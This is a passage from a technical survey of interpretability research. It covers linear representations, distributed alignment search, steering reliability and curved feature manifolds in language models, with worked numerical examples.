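for each pair's difference Δ. Neither term can reach zero, so Δ keeps growing, and what matters is the direction in which it grows.

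Suppose λ_F = (1, 0) and λ_M = (0, −1), and that Δ₁ starts at (2, 0) and Δ₂ at (0, 3), which are at right angles. If gradient descent takes very small steps, each coordinate that starts at *s* equals log(*t* + eˢ) at time *t*. At *t* = 1,000, both differences are approximately (6.9, 6.9). The starting points hardly matter by then, because both pairs respond to the same two texts. Jiang and colleagues prove that the differences align like this in general when the text vectors are fixed and training involves a single concept. If the network also learns the text vectors, and they start out perpendicular and equally long, the difference between them ends up in the same direction too.

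Jiang and colleagues tested this in a less restricted setting by training models on artificial data with three to seven concepts that depended on one another in random ways. For each concept, the average cosine between word differences was between 0.97 and 1.00. In LLaMA-2, they averaged the differences between French and Spanish versions of the same passages and compared the result with 27 directions calculated from pairs of words. Its cosines with the related language directions were higher than with the others, but well below those in the simulations. Jiang and colleagues suggest that real concepts may need more than one dimension.

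Like Park and colleagues' theory, the argument covers only the last layer. It can't explain the Othello result, because the state of a square is not a property of the next move, and the probes could detect it many layers earlier. Lee and colleagues report that probing and steering for six behaviours worked best at layer 15 of one 28-layer model. They also note that the nonlinear representations in their survey came most often from the last layer, where the theory gives the strongest reason to expect linear ones. It is still an open question why linear structure should be clearest in the middle of a network.

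A simpler explanation applies to every layer. If a feature lies along a direction, a neuron in the next layer can detect it in a single step by aligning its weights with that direction, and each neuron can detect a different combination of features. If the feature were instead encoded as the exclusive-or of two bits, the network would need an extra layer to decode it first. Nanda and colleagues offer this as a possible reason for linear features and leave a complete explanation to future work. Linear features are convenient for this reason, but a network with spare layers could still decode more complicated representations.

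### How many features fit

Linear storage would be a poor explanation of what language models do if it left room for too few concepts. Garg and colleagues calculated how many dimensions a network needs to store *m* possible features so that the strength of each can be recovered to within a small error. They use the version of linearity in which the activation vector is a sum of feature vectors, and assume that at most *k* features are active at once.

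The number of dimensions needed to recover *k* active features out of *m* depends on the method of recovery. A linear probe for "cat" also picks up a little of every other active feature whose vector overlaps with the probe. Each overlap has to be smaller than about 1/*k* of the permitted error, or the errors could add up to too much. Random vectors have overlaps this small once there are about *k*² log *m* dimensions, and Garg and colleagues prove that no other arrangement can do much better. A nonlinear method can search for the fewest features that together produce the activation vector, and earlier results from signal processing show that this takes only about *k* log(*m*/*k*) dimensions.

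For a million possible features, and leaving out constant factors, the formulas give:

| Features active at once | Nonlinear recovery | Linear probes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 115 | about 1,400 |
| 100 | about 920 | about 138,000 |

These numbers leave out constants, so they aren't estimates for a real model, but they show how differently the two requirements grow. With ten times as many active features, nonlinear recovery needs about eight times as many dimensions, and linear probes need a hundred times as many. In both cases, if the number of active features is fixed, the number of possible features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. A layer can therefore store far more features than it has neurons and still allow a linear probe to read each one, which removes one objection to the linear representation hypothesis.

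The gap also makes it more plausible that networks store some features in a form that linear probes can't read. Garg and colleagues prove essentially the same lower bound for yes-or-no features when the probe has a threshold and an increasing activation function, so a single neuron doesn't escape the linear limit. If many features are active at once, a network could save space by adding their vectors together and using several later neurons to determine which ones are present. We can't tell from the mathematics whether trained networks do this. Garg and colleagues also point out that a layer with *d* neurons can apply only *d* linear probes, so the next layer can't read out an exponential number of features one by one.

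Their results also show that features can be read linearly without being nearly perpendicular to each other. Each feature's probe only needs to be nearly perpendicular to the vectors for other features, much as a steering vector in Park and colleagues' theory has to be perpendicular to the reading directions of other concepts. If the vector for "cat" is (1, 0) and the vector for "happy" is (1, 1), the probe (1, −1) reads "cat" perfectly. In larger spaces, linear probes can separate features even when all their vectors point in nearly the same direction, although this requires longer vectors.

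### Where the evidence weakens

If linear structure came only from the network's design, we would expect to find it for everything the network has learned. Lee and colleagues describe a result from 2025 that goes against this. Merullo and colleagues studied facts that link a subject to an object, such as a country to its capital. They asked whether one matrix *W* and one constant vector *b*, the same for every country, could turn the subject's activation vector into the object's:

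*h*(object) = *W h*(subject) + *b*.

In GPT-J and OLMo 7B, this worked for relations whose subjects and objects often appeared together in the training data, such as country and capital, but failed for rarer combinations, such as company and chief executive. Hernandez and colleagues had earlier found the same contrast between these two relations, even though the model had learned both well.

The softmax output and the matrix multiplications are the same for both relations, so neither can be the full explanation. Frequency in the training data may be a cause, but frequent relations could also differ from rare ones in other ways, and Lee and colleagues consider the question open. More important for interpretability, a model can answer correctly without the linear structure, so we can't infer from its accuracy on a relation which kind of representation it has.

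Steering is less reliable than its best-known examples suggest. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, examined 36 sets of questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality, using Llama 2-7B-Chat. A steering vector here is the average difference between activations for answers that show a behaviour and answers that don't. Earlier studies had found that adding this vector usually has the intended effect on average, but has no effect or the opposite effect on some questions, and that some behaviours can't be steered this way at all.

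Braun found that steering is more likely to work when the individual activation differences point in similar directions before they are averaged, and when the two kinds of answer separate well along the steering vector. The agreement between the differences measures how close the behaviour is to having a single direction. Braun concludes that when the differences disagree and the answers separate poorly, the behaviour has a nonlinear representation that one added vector can't approximate.

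The evidence fits that explanation but doesn't prove it, because the differences would also disagree if the questions under one heading tested several behaviours, each with its own direction, or if the labels were noisy. Braun also calculated vectors from prompts written in seven ways. The vectors pointed in clearly different directions but worked about equally well, and the same behaviours tended to be easy or hard to steer whichever prompts Braun used. Steering success therefore doesn't identify a unique direction for a behaviour, and better prompts alone are unlikely to make the hard behaviours easy to steer.

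## How subspace interchange methods work and what they assume

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which found the rotated axes in the hierarchical equality network, uses a causal model's predictions to learn which subspace to swap. Geiger and colleagues introduced it in 2023, and other researchers have since applied it to much larger language models.

### Distributed alignment search step by step

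*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) uses DAS to study how the language model Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The paper's causal model has one variable for the starting month, one for the number of months to add, and one for the answer. Before running DAS, the researcher has to choose a variable, a layer, a token position and a number of dimensions, *k*, such as the starting month, layer 18, the last token and *k* = 8.

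Next, we make training pairs. Suppose the base input is "two months after April" and the source input is "six months after October." The correct answers are June and April. If we replace the base's starting month with the source's, the causal model computes two months after October, so the training label for this pair is December. As in the hierarchical equality swap, neither input has that answer on its own.

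DAS then looks for a matrix *R* with *k* columns. Each column is an arrow of length one in activation space, and the columns are at right angles to one another, so they are orthonormal. Multiplying an activation vector by *R*ᵀ gives *k* numbers, its projections onto the arrows. The swap is

*h*_new = *h*_base + *R*(*R*ᵀ*h*_source − *R*ᵀ*h*_base).

The part in brackets is the difference between the source's *k* coordinates and the base's. Multiplying by *R* turns that difference back into a vector in activation space, and adding it to *h*_base gives the base the source's coordinates. The part of *h*_base orthogonal to the columns of *R* stays the same. With *k* = 1, this is the formula that corrected the two-neuron network.

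To train *R*, the researcher runs the network on the base input, makes the swap and looks at the probability of the label. Gradient descent adjusts *R* to reduce

the average over training pairs of −log P(label | base input, with *h*_new in place of *h*_base).

The network's weights stay frozen, so training can only change which subspace DAS swaps. The last step is to measure IIA on pairs not used in training. Feucht and colleagues trained a separate matrix for each value of *k* from 1 to 8 on the months task, and the largest *k* usually worked best. For both the starting month and the number of months to add, IIA was above 95% partway through layer 18.

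The choice of *k* matters because a swap has to copy one variable and leave the others unchanged. If *k* equals the full number of dimensions, the swap replaces the whole vector, and the network gives the source's answer, April, provided the answer depends only on that vector. If *k* is too small, the swap may leave part of the starting month in place.

The individual columns of *R* have no special meaning. If we rotate them within the subspace they span, *RR*ᵀ stays the same, and so does the result of every swap. DAS therefore identifies a subspace but doesn't determine which directions inside it correspond to concepts.

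### One swap by hand

Take a layer with two neurons, a base vector (3, 1) and a source vector (0, 2), and let *R* be the single arrow (1, 1)/√2. The projections are

*R*ᵀ*h*_base = (3 + 1)/√2 = 2.83 and *R*ᵀ*h*_source = (0 + 2)/√2 = 1.41.

The difference is −1.41, and multiplying it by *R* gives (−1, −1). The new vector is (3, 1) + (−1, −1) = (2, 0). Its coordinates add up to 2, like the source's, and differ by 2, like the base's. If later layers use the sum for one variable and the difference for another, the swap has changed the first variable and left the second unchanged.

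Swapping whole neurons can't transfer the sum without changing the difference. Copying neuron 1 gives (0, 1), and copying neuron 2 gives (3, 2). Their sums, 1 and 5, match neither input's sum, and the difference changes in both cases. Copying both neurons gives the right sum but also copies the difference.

A neuron swap is the special case in which every column of *R* points along a neuron's axis. DAS can also choose other directions, and it can search among them with gradient descent because rotating *R* slightly changes the loss only slightly. A search over groups of neurons has to try them one by one. A layer of 32 neurons has about 600 million groups of 16, and Geiger and colleagues estimated that testing them all would take about 19 years, whereas DAS took about eight minutes. Their brute-force baseline therefore tested only 32 groups of adjacent neurons.

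### Learning the size of the subspace

DAS still needs a separate training run for every subspace size *k*. If layers have 1,024 dimensions, a complete search would take 1,024 runs at each layer and position. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which learns *k* during training.

Boundless DAS learns a rotation of the whole space and a boundary *b*. Coordinates before the boundary come from the source and coordinates after it come from the base. A sharp boundary would give gradient descent nothing to follow, so at first the swap mixes the two inputs. For a single variable, the new value of coordinate *i* is approximately

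*mᵢ* × (source value) + (1 − *mᵢ*) × (base value), with *mᵢ* = 1 / (1 + exp((*i* − *b*)/β)).

If *b* = 10 and β = 1, coordinate 8 takes 88% of its value from the source and coordinate 12 takes 12%. Training gradually lowers β, which sharpens the boundary. At β = 0.1, the shares are almost exactly 100% and 0%. For the final test, Wu and colleagues round every *mᵢ* to 0 or 1, which turns the mixture back into an ordinary subspace swap. If the causal model has several variables, each gets its own block of coordinates with a boundary at each end.

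Wu and colleagues used the method on Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They prompted it to say yes only if an item's price lay between two limits, and it answered correctly 85% of the time. They tested four causal models, all of which solve the task perfectly.

| Causal model | What DAS tries to swap | Highest IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Whether the price is above the lower limit | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
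| Left and right boundary | That, and whether the price is below the upper limit | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| Mid-point distance | The midpoint between the limits | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| Bracket identity | The two limits, as one variable | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

For example, suppose the base has limits of $2.50 and $7.50 and a price of $1.50, and the source has limits of $3.50 and $8.50 and a price of $9.50. The answer is no for both. If we replace the base's value of "above the lower limit" with the source's, the causal model predicts yes.

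The two boundary models did much better than a random rotation, and the other two did only slightly better. These scores are the best across many positions, seven layers and three training runs, which favours all four models. The alignments also transferred to new prompts, which is more convincing. A rotation trained with limits of $5.49 and $8.49 reached an IIA of 0.95 with limits of $2.51 and $5.51. Another rotation still worked when the prompt asked for "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no". In the successful runs, each variable took up 5–10% of the space, or about 200 to 400 of Alpaca's 4,096 dimensions.

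Wu and colleagues also ran the method on a network of similar size with random weights, which couldn't do the task. IIA reached 69%, compared with 66% for always giving the most common answer, and fell to zero in the transfer tests. Geiger and colleagues had seen a related effect in small random networks, where DAS could raise IIA only if the hidden layer was far larger than the input. A search over enough dimensions can find accidental structure, so the transfer tests are stronger evidence about Alpaca than the 0.90 alone.

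Boundless DAS doesn't choose the layer or the token position. *PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) reduces this search by first swapping many candidate pieces of the network without training any rotation. It selects the pieces whose effects on the output best match the changes that the causal model predicts, then runs DAS only there. On a multiple-choice task with Gemma-2-2B, this cut the running time about twentyfold, with accuracy close to that of a full search.

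### Four assumptions behind a swap

Distributed alignment search (DAS) changes the coordinates of the activation vector so that it becomes a stack of blocks, with one block for each variable in the causal model and one for everything else (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025, *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*). Replacing a variable's block should then change that variable "without affecting other information" (*Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, 2025). This works only if four conditions hold.

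1. **The variable lies in the same subspace for every input.** DAS uses one matrix *R* for all pairs. Suppose a network stores *p* in neuron 1 and *q* in neuron 2 when the text is English, but the other way round when it is French. Copying neuron 1 from a French source into an English base would put the source's *q* where the base's *p* should be. Copying both neurons would always bring *q* along with *p*. In their 2025 theory of causal abstraction, Geiger and colleagues give a minimum condition: if two inputs have the same coordinates in the subspace, they must have the same value of the variable. Otherwise the causal model is not an abstraction of the network under that alignment.

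2. **Different variables lie in separable subspaces.** For DAS, this means subspaces at right angles. Suppose *h* = *p*(1, 0) + *q*(1, 1), the base has *p* = 0 and *q* = 1, and the source has *p* = 1 and *q* = 0. The vectors are (1, 1) and (1, 0), and replacing only *p* should give (2, 1). But both vectors have the same projection onto (1, 0), so a swap along that arrow changes nothing. A swap along (1, −1) sets *p* correctly but changes *q* from 1 to 0.5. The trouble is that (1, −1) reads *p* and (1, 0) changes it, while DAS has to read and write with the same arrow. Grant and colleagues allow any invertible linear map, which can use a different arrow for each.

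3. **The rest of the activation keeps its meaning after the swap.** The swap leaves the numbers outside the subspace unchanged, but their meaning could depend on what is inside it. Imagine an Othello network with one neuron for whose turn it is and another for whether a certain disc is "mine" or "yours". If we change the turn from Black to White and leave the second neuron at "mine", the disc has changed from black to white. A causal model with separate variables for the turn and the disc's colour would predict that the colour stays the same.

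4. **Later layers treat the swapped vector normally.** The new vector combines parts from two inputs, and possibly no single input would produce it. Grant and colleagues point out that researchers often leave this assumption untested, and they found that DAS and other common methods do produce vectors outside the network's usual range. If later layers respond to such a vector in an unusual way, the output may not reflect how the network normally works.

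A concept can satisfy some of these assumptions but not others. In the example with non-perpendicular arrows, *p* has its own direction and a linear probe reads it perfectly, but no orthogonal swap can replace it exactly. Evidence that a concept has a direction or is linearly readable therefore doesn't guarantee that DAS will work.

### What the score can and can't settle

A high IIA supports the proposed match on the pairs tested, but Chang and colleagues note that it doesn't by itself establish an exact abstraction. It also doesn't show how the subspace represents the variable. Geiger and colleagues trained BERT to decide whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". Their causal model had a variable for whether the first word entails the second, and DAS found a subspace for it with an IIA of 1.00. A second search inside that subspace,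 for the identity of one of the words, reached 0.98. The subspace seems to have held the two words separately, so swapping it replaced the relation by replacing both words. The same check on the hierarchical equality network gave a score of about 0.5, which is chance, so that network had stored the relation itself.

A low IIA is harder to interpret. Sometimes researchers have intervened at the wrong location. In Feucht and colleagues' experiment, IIA for the starting month fell by about 80 points immediately after the step in layer 18 that combines that month with the number of months to add, although the network had used the starting month just before. The subspace may also be too small, or training may have stopped at a poor solution. The network's mistakes lower IIA too. On inputs that Alpaca got wrong, the highest IIA for the left and right boundary model was 0.71, compared with 0.86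 overall. Researchers can check these explanations by trying other locations and subspace sizes, repeating the training and looking at the network's errors.

If IIA stays low after all that, either the network does not represent the variable or it represents the variable in a form that no subspace isolates.

As an example of the second case, suppose two neurons hold two bits, *a* and *b*, each +1 or −1, and later layers read each bit from the sign of its neuron. The network outputs one of four labels, depending on *a* and on *V*, where *V* is whether the two bits differ. To replace *V*, we have to keep the base's *a* and set *b* so that *V* matches its value in the source. With a base of (1, 1) and a source of (−1, 1), the correct result is (1, −1). Both inputs have *b* = 1, so copying *b* from the source can't produce this result.

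There are four possible bases and four possible sources, which makes 16 pairs.

| What we swap | Pairs with the correct output |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 of 16 |
| The neuron for *a* | 4 of 16 |
| The neuron for *b* | 8 of 16 |
| Both neurons | 8 of 16 |
| The best tilted arrow | 10 of 16 |

No subspace gets more than 10 of 16 right (62.5%), although the vector completely determines *V* and the output depends on *V*. A nonlinear alignment map with coordinates *a* and *a* × *b* would get all 16 right, because the product alone determines *V*. One could object that the network hasn't computed *V* at this layer and holds only the bits needed to compute it later. The IIA alone isn't enough to settle that question, or to distinguish this network from one in which *V* plays no role.

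Wu and colleagues acknowledge that failing to find causal structure does not prove it is missing, because the method might miss variables represented in a "highly non-linear way" and because researchers can only test the causal models they think of. Geiger and colleagues had accepted that some variables might need a nonlinear map, but thought such maps were unlikely to be necessary in practice because the connections inside neural networks are linear. They left the question to future work.

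A low score is more informative when a rival hypothesis scores well at the same site. In Alpaca, the high IIA for the boundary checks shows that the search could find variables of that kind, so a general failure of training is unlikely to explain the midpoint's 0.70. But this comparison works only between variables that the network would store in similar ways. The boundary checks are yes-or-no variables that need only two distinguishable values, while the midpoint is a number, whose possible values can lie along a curve.

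## Features that curve inside a linear subspace

Representations of ordered quantities such as dates, ages and counts often lie along a curve in activation space, and those of repeating quantities such as days of the week can form a loop. The direction from one value to the next changes along the curve, but the whole curve can still fit inside a small linear subspace, as a circle fits inside a plane. A method that assumes one direction per feature therefore fails here, while a method that swaps activations across a whole subspace may still work.

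### Days of the week on a circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found loops for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2, an early language model, and for days and months in Mistral 7B. They first needed a test for whether a feature really has more than one dimension, since any two unrelated one-dimensional features also span a plane. They call a feature reducible if we can rotate and shift its coordinates so that they split into two parts that either

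- are statistically independent, as the latitude and longitude of a place might be, or
- are never active together, as when each breed of dog has a direction of its own.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift makes it meet either condition. Real activations never meet these conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measured how close each feature came. One score measures how much the first coordinate reveals about the second, at the rotation where it reveals least. The other measures how many of the points fit into a narrow band around a line.

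An idealised example shows why a circle does badly on both. Suppose the seven days of the week lie at equal steps of 51.4 degrees around a circle of radius one, starting with Monday.

| Day | Horizontal coordinate | Vertical coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | −0.90 | −0.43 |
| Saturday | −0.22 | −0.97 |
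| Sunday | 0.62 | −0.78 |

If the horizontal coordinate is −0.22, the vertical one must be 0.97 or −0.97, so the two are strongly dependent, and rotating the axes doesn't make them independent. No straight line passes through more than two of the seven days.

Engels and colleagues searched for multi-dimensional features without choosing concepts such as weekdays in advance. They took the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder, grouped the vectors that pointed in similar directions, and rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. This method relies on the autoencoder being trained to use few vectors at once. Two vectors at right angles could describe every point on a circle, but both would usually have to be active, so the autoencoder learns many vectors that each cover a short stretch of the circle. Out of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the groups for weekdays, years and months ranked 9th, 15th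 and 28th on the combined scores.

To test whether models use the loops, Engels and colleagues asked questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the loops but answered only 8 and 10, so a model can have them without being able to calculate with them.

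They then intervened at the token for the starting day, using a plane in which the days formed a circle. They inserted the ideal point for a different day and replaced everything outside the plane with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as copying the whole activation vector from a prompt about that day. When they tried points inside and outside the circle, Mistral's answer followed the point's angle. The activations for phrases such as "very late on Monday" also fell between those for Monday and Tuesday.

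Engels and colleagues could not explain why they found so few other interpretable loops. Such features may be rare, or they may have more dimensions than the search could handle.

### Swapping one coordinate or the whole plane

Suppose the base input asks what day is two days after Monday, and the source input asks what day is five days after Thursday. If we replace only the starting day, a causal model of the task predicts two days after Thursday, which is Saturday. The swap therefore has to change Monday's coordinates, (1, 0), to Thursday's, (−0.90, 0.43), without changing the representation of "two".

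Copying only the horizontal coordinate gives (−0.90, 0), which is inside the circle and exactly halfway between Thursday and Friday. Copying only the vertical coordinate gives (1, 0.43), which is outside the circle and still closest to Monday. The result can also be closest to a third day. With Tuesday as the base and Saturday as the source, copying the horizontal coordinate gives (−0.22, 0.78), which is closest to Wednesday. Over all 49 combinations of base and source, copying the horizontal coordinate gives a point closest to the source's day only 21 times.

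Copying both coordinates gives the source's point exactly for all 49 combinations. Everything perpendicular to the plane stays the same, including the number of days to add if the network stores it there. DAS with two dimensions could learn this swap because it copies points within the subspace even if they don't lie on a line.

Averaging two days fails for a similar reason. The midpoint of Monday and Thursday is (0.05, 0.22), which is 0.22 from the centre, while every real day is at distance 1. Its angle is halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday, so a later layer that reads the angle would get a reasonable answer, but from a weak signal. On the straight path from Monday to Thursday, the closest day is Monday for the first 36% of the way and Thursday for the last 36%. Tuesday and Wednesday are each the closest day for only 14% of the way, and the path stays within 0.36 of the centre during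 that stretch.

Circles therefore refute the claim that every feature has its own direction, but every feature could still have its own subspace. An earlier version of Engels and colleagues' paper was titled *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*. After the discussion that followed, they added a note that their loops are linear in that they lie in a low-dimensional subspace, and nonlinear only in that this subspace has more than one dimension.

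### Why a network might bend a line

The loops in real models are less regular than the idealised week. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) plotted Mistral's representations of weekdays and months in three dimensions and found that both loops also rise and fall along the third, which the usual two-dimensional plot hides. Swapping only the plane of such a loop would leave part of the day or month representation unchanged, so a complete swap needs at least three dimensions.

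Their explanation for the extra dimensions starts from the fact that each neuron in the next layer takes a weighted sum of the coordinates. If a network stores a number *z* along a straight line, any weighted sum can only rise or fall steadily with *z*. A neuron with a threshold can detect "more than 3" but not "exactly 3". Suppose the network instead stores the pair (*z*, *z*²), which traces a parabola. A neuron can then compute

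6*z* − *z*² − 8 = 1 − (*z* − 3)².

This is 1 when *z* is 3, 0 when *z* is 2 or 4, and negative for every other whole number. With a threshold at zero, the neuron responds only to 3, and other weights would pick out other numbers. Adding a *z*³ coordinate would allow still more functions, but the curve would then take up another dimension.

Modell and colleagues assume a continuous one-to-one match between a feature's values and their directions in activation space. The representation must then have the same basic form as the feature, so a range of values becomes a curve, a cycle becomes a loop, and separate items become separate points. For the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2, the order of the points along the curve matched the calendar with a rank correlation above 0.99.

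They also assume that, for nearby values, cosine similarity depends only on the distance between the values and falls as that distance grows. They prove that distance along the curve is then proportional to distance between the values:

length along the curve = √(−2*g*′(0)) × distance between the values,

where *g* is the function that turns a squared distance into a cosine similarity. On the weekday circle, two days separated by a small angle δ have a cosine similarity of about 1 − δ²/2, so *g*′(0) is −1/2 and the factor is 1. Thursday is three times as far from Monday as Tuesday is, if we measure around the circle. In a straight line it is only about 2.2 times as far. The argument shows why curves would be useful to a network, but not how training produces them.

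### Counting characters

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found a curve whose bends have a clear function. They studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. If the limit is 50 characters and the current line has 42, a space and "tin" will fit, but a space and "aluminum" will not. The model receives only tokens, so it has to compute the line's length.

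Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activation vectors for each number of characters in a line of text, from 1 to 150, and found that the averages formed a twisting curve. Capturing 95% of their variation took six dimensions, whereas a straight line would have needed one. A linear probe still predicted the character count with an R² of 0.985, where 1 is perfect, which would normally count as strong evidence for a linear representation. The probe succeeded because the curve also moves steadily in one direction overall.

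Gurnee and colleagues also describe the same curve using ten sparse-autoencoder features, each of which responds to a range of counts, such as 35–55 or 45–65. For most counts, two features are active, and their relative strengths show where the count falls between them. Separate autoencoder features therefore don't show that the network has separate concepts, since the features may be pieces of one curve. Gurnee and colleagues say the curve has this shape because a single dimension can't distinguish the counts well enough and giving each count its own dimension would be wasteful, which fits Modell and colleagues' argument.

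The six-dimensional subspace behaves as a unit. Deleting it had a large effect only when the next token was a line break. In the example with 42 characters, replacing the average for 42 with the average for another count within this subspace alone changed whether the model started a new line.

The model also uses this curvature to estimate how many characters remain in the line. Line width has its own curve, and certain attention heads rotate one curve to line up with the other at a fixed offset. The dot product between them is then large when the number of characters remaining falls in a particular range. Several heads with different offsets together give a precise estimate. Other models could share this shape, and *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) suggests a helix-like curve as a reasonable training target for improving line breaks in Llama-3.1-8B.

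### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B add two numbers below 100. In GPT-J, one direction rises roughly in proportion to the number. Other parts of the activation repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark combined these patterns, and a slower one that repeats every 100, into one formula for the activation vector of a number *a*:

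*h*(*a*) = *C* × [*a*, and cos(2π*a*/*T*) and sin(2π*a*/*T*) for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100],

where *C* is a matrix that they fitted to the data. A line and one circle together trace a helix, like a spiral staircase. Here four circles share one line, and the whole shape takes nine coordinates.

On such circles, adding numbers means adding angles. On the circle with *T* = 10, the number 37 is at 252 degrees (as are 7 and 17) and 25 is at 180 degrees. The sum is 432 degrees, or 72 after a full turn, which is the position of 2. On the circle with *T* = 100, the numbers 37 and 25 are at 133.2 and 90 degrees, and their sum, 223.2, is the position of 62. Researchers call this the Clock algorithm. With perfect precision, the *T* = 100 circle would be enough, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on it. They are 36 degrees apart on the *T* = 10 circle, so noise is less likely to change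 the last digit.

To test the formula, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran the model on a sum with the wrong first number, replaced that number's activation vector with one reconstructed for the right number, and measured how much the model's score for the correct answer rose. They compared the helix reconstruction with the real vector and with reconstructions from the principal components (the directions of greatest variation) and from a polynomial in *a*.

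| Task | Real vector | Principal components | Helix | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* + *b* | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 | 3.09 |
| *a* − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 | 2.93 |
| *a* ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 4.55 |
| *a* × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 | 4.84 |
| Solve *x* − *a* = 0 | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 | 2.98 |

The helix did best of the three reconstructions for addition and subtraction but worse than the principal components on the other three tasks, so the vectors contain something useful that the formula leaves out. A helix fitted to numbers in random order had no causal effect, which suggests the formula isn't so flexible that it would fit any data. The evidence for the algorithm is less complete. Kantamneni and Tegmark showed which layers of GPT-J turn the helices for *a* and *b* into one for *a* + *b*, but could not isolate how those layers do it. The helix for the sum also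 had less effect in Llama-3.1-8B than in the other models.

### Steering along the curve

If the values of a feature lie on a curve, adding a fixed vector will usually push the activation off it. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tested what this does to a model's output. They gave Llama 3.1 8B questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, and fitted a curve to the activations in four steps:

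1. Record the activation vectors at layer 28.
2. Keep the 64 dimensions with the most variation.
3. Average all the vectors with the same correct answer, such as Wednesday.
4. Draw a smooth curve through the averages in order, using a cubic spline, which joins short cubic curves end to end.

They fitted a second curve to the model's outputs. For each answer, they averaged the probabilities the model gave to each of the seven days and to all other words combined. They took square roots, so that straight-line distance became a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, and drew a spline through the results. The output curve for weekdays was also a loop, because the model gave most of the remaining probability to the days next to the right one.

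The table shows how well distances between activations predicted distances along the output curve, and how far the outputs deviated from that curve when Wurgaft and colleagues steered the model. Smaller deviations are better.

| Task | Correlation, distance along the activation curve | Correlation, straight-line distance | Straying, curved steering | Straying, straight steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
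| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The gap between the two correlations is larger than a circle alone would explain. For equally spaced points on a perfect circle, straight-line distance and distance around the circle have a correlation of about 0.99 with seven points and 0.97 with twelve. The much lower 0.53 for months suggests that the loop is strongly bent or uneven, which is consistent with Modell and colleagues' three-dimensional plots.

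For each pair of values, such as Tuesday and Friday, Wurgaft and colleagues steered the model by replacing the activation with each of 50 points along a path between them. On the curved path, the probability moved steadily from each day to the next. On the straight path, it jumped between days that aren't neighbours, which they call teleportation, and near the middle the model sometimes gave more probability to unrelated words than to any single day. The idealised circle shows a milder form of this, since a straight path passes the days in between quickly and with a weak signal. Both paths end at the same point, so the choice matters most when aiming for an intermediate value or steering only part of the way.

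The straying score favours outputs that look like the model's ordinary ones, and the curved path runs through averages of ordinary activations, so some of its advantage is built in. Wurgaft and colleagues ran a more convincing test in the other direction. They chose a path along the output curve and searched for activations that would produce it, without using the activation curve in the search. For weekdays, the path they found matched the activation curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. For ages, the values were 0.47 and 0.24. The search covered only 32 of the 64 dimensions used to fit the curve, so it could not have found a very different route elsewhere in the activation space.

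Curved steering also needs more information than adding a vector does. In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) point out that someone has to label the activations, order the labels and decide whether the curve closes into a loop. They instead trained a network to learn a suitable geometry from differences between outputs. Its paths stayed closer to natural outputs than the spline's for weekdays and months, but not for letters and ages. They also caution that the data are a few hundred distinct facts in several phrasings, so a smooth curve is a useful approximation that may not exist in the model itself.

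### Month arithmetic without the month circle

Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B answers "what month is six months after August?" by adding 8 and 6 to get 14, using the same machinery as for ordinary sums, and then converting 14 to February. Another method would be to rotate around the circle of months. August is at 240 degrees and six months is half a turn, so the result is 420 degrees, or 60, which is February. The two methods always give the same month, so we can't tell from correct answers which one the model uses.

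The circle's location is one reason to doubt the rotation. Feucht and colleagues' DAS results showed that the final token holds the starting month and the number of months to add until a step in layer 18 combines them. Immediately after that step, a subspace for the answer had an IIA of 100%. They then trained probes for circles, as Engels and colleagues had. The probes found the month circle at the starting month's token in every layer, but could not reliably find one at the final token until layers 22 to 25, several layers after the model had combined the two inputs.

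Copying activations between tasks gives more direct evidence. When Feucht and colleagues copied the activations in the answer subspace from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model answered February. At layer 18, this worked about as often as the model gets such questions right on its own. The copied sum also produced the matching answer at least 40% of the time for weekdays and hours.

In the other direction, they copied from the question about August into an ordinary sum, and the model answered 14. Across all the month questions, it gave the predicted number more than 60% of the time and never gave a month. That figure includes answers exactly 100 too high, such as 114. Feucht and colleagues found periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which all divide 100, so 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle.

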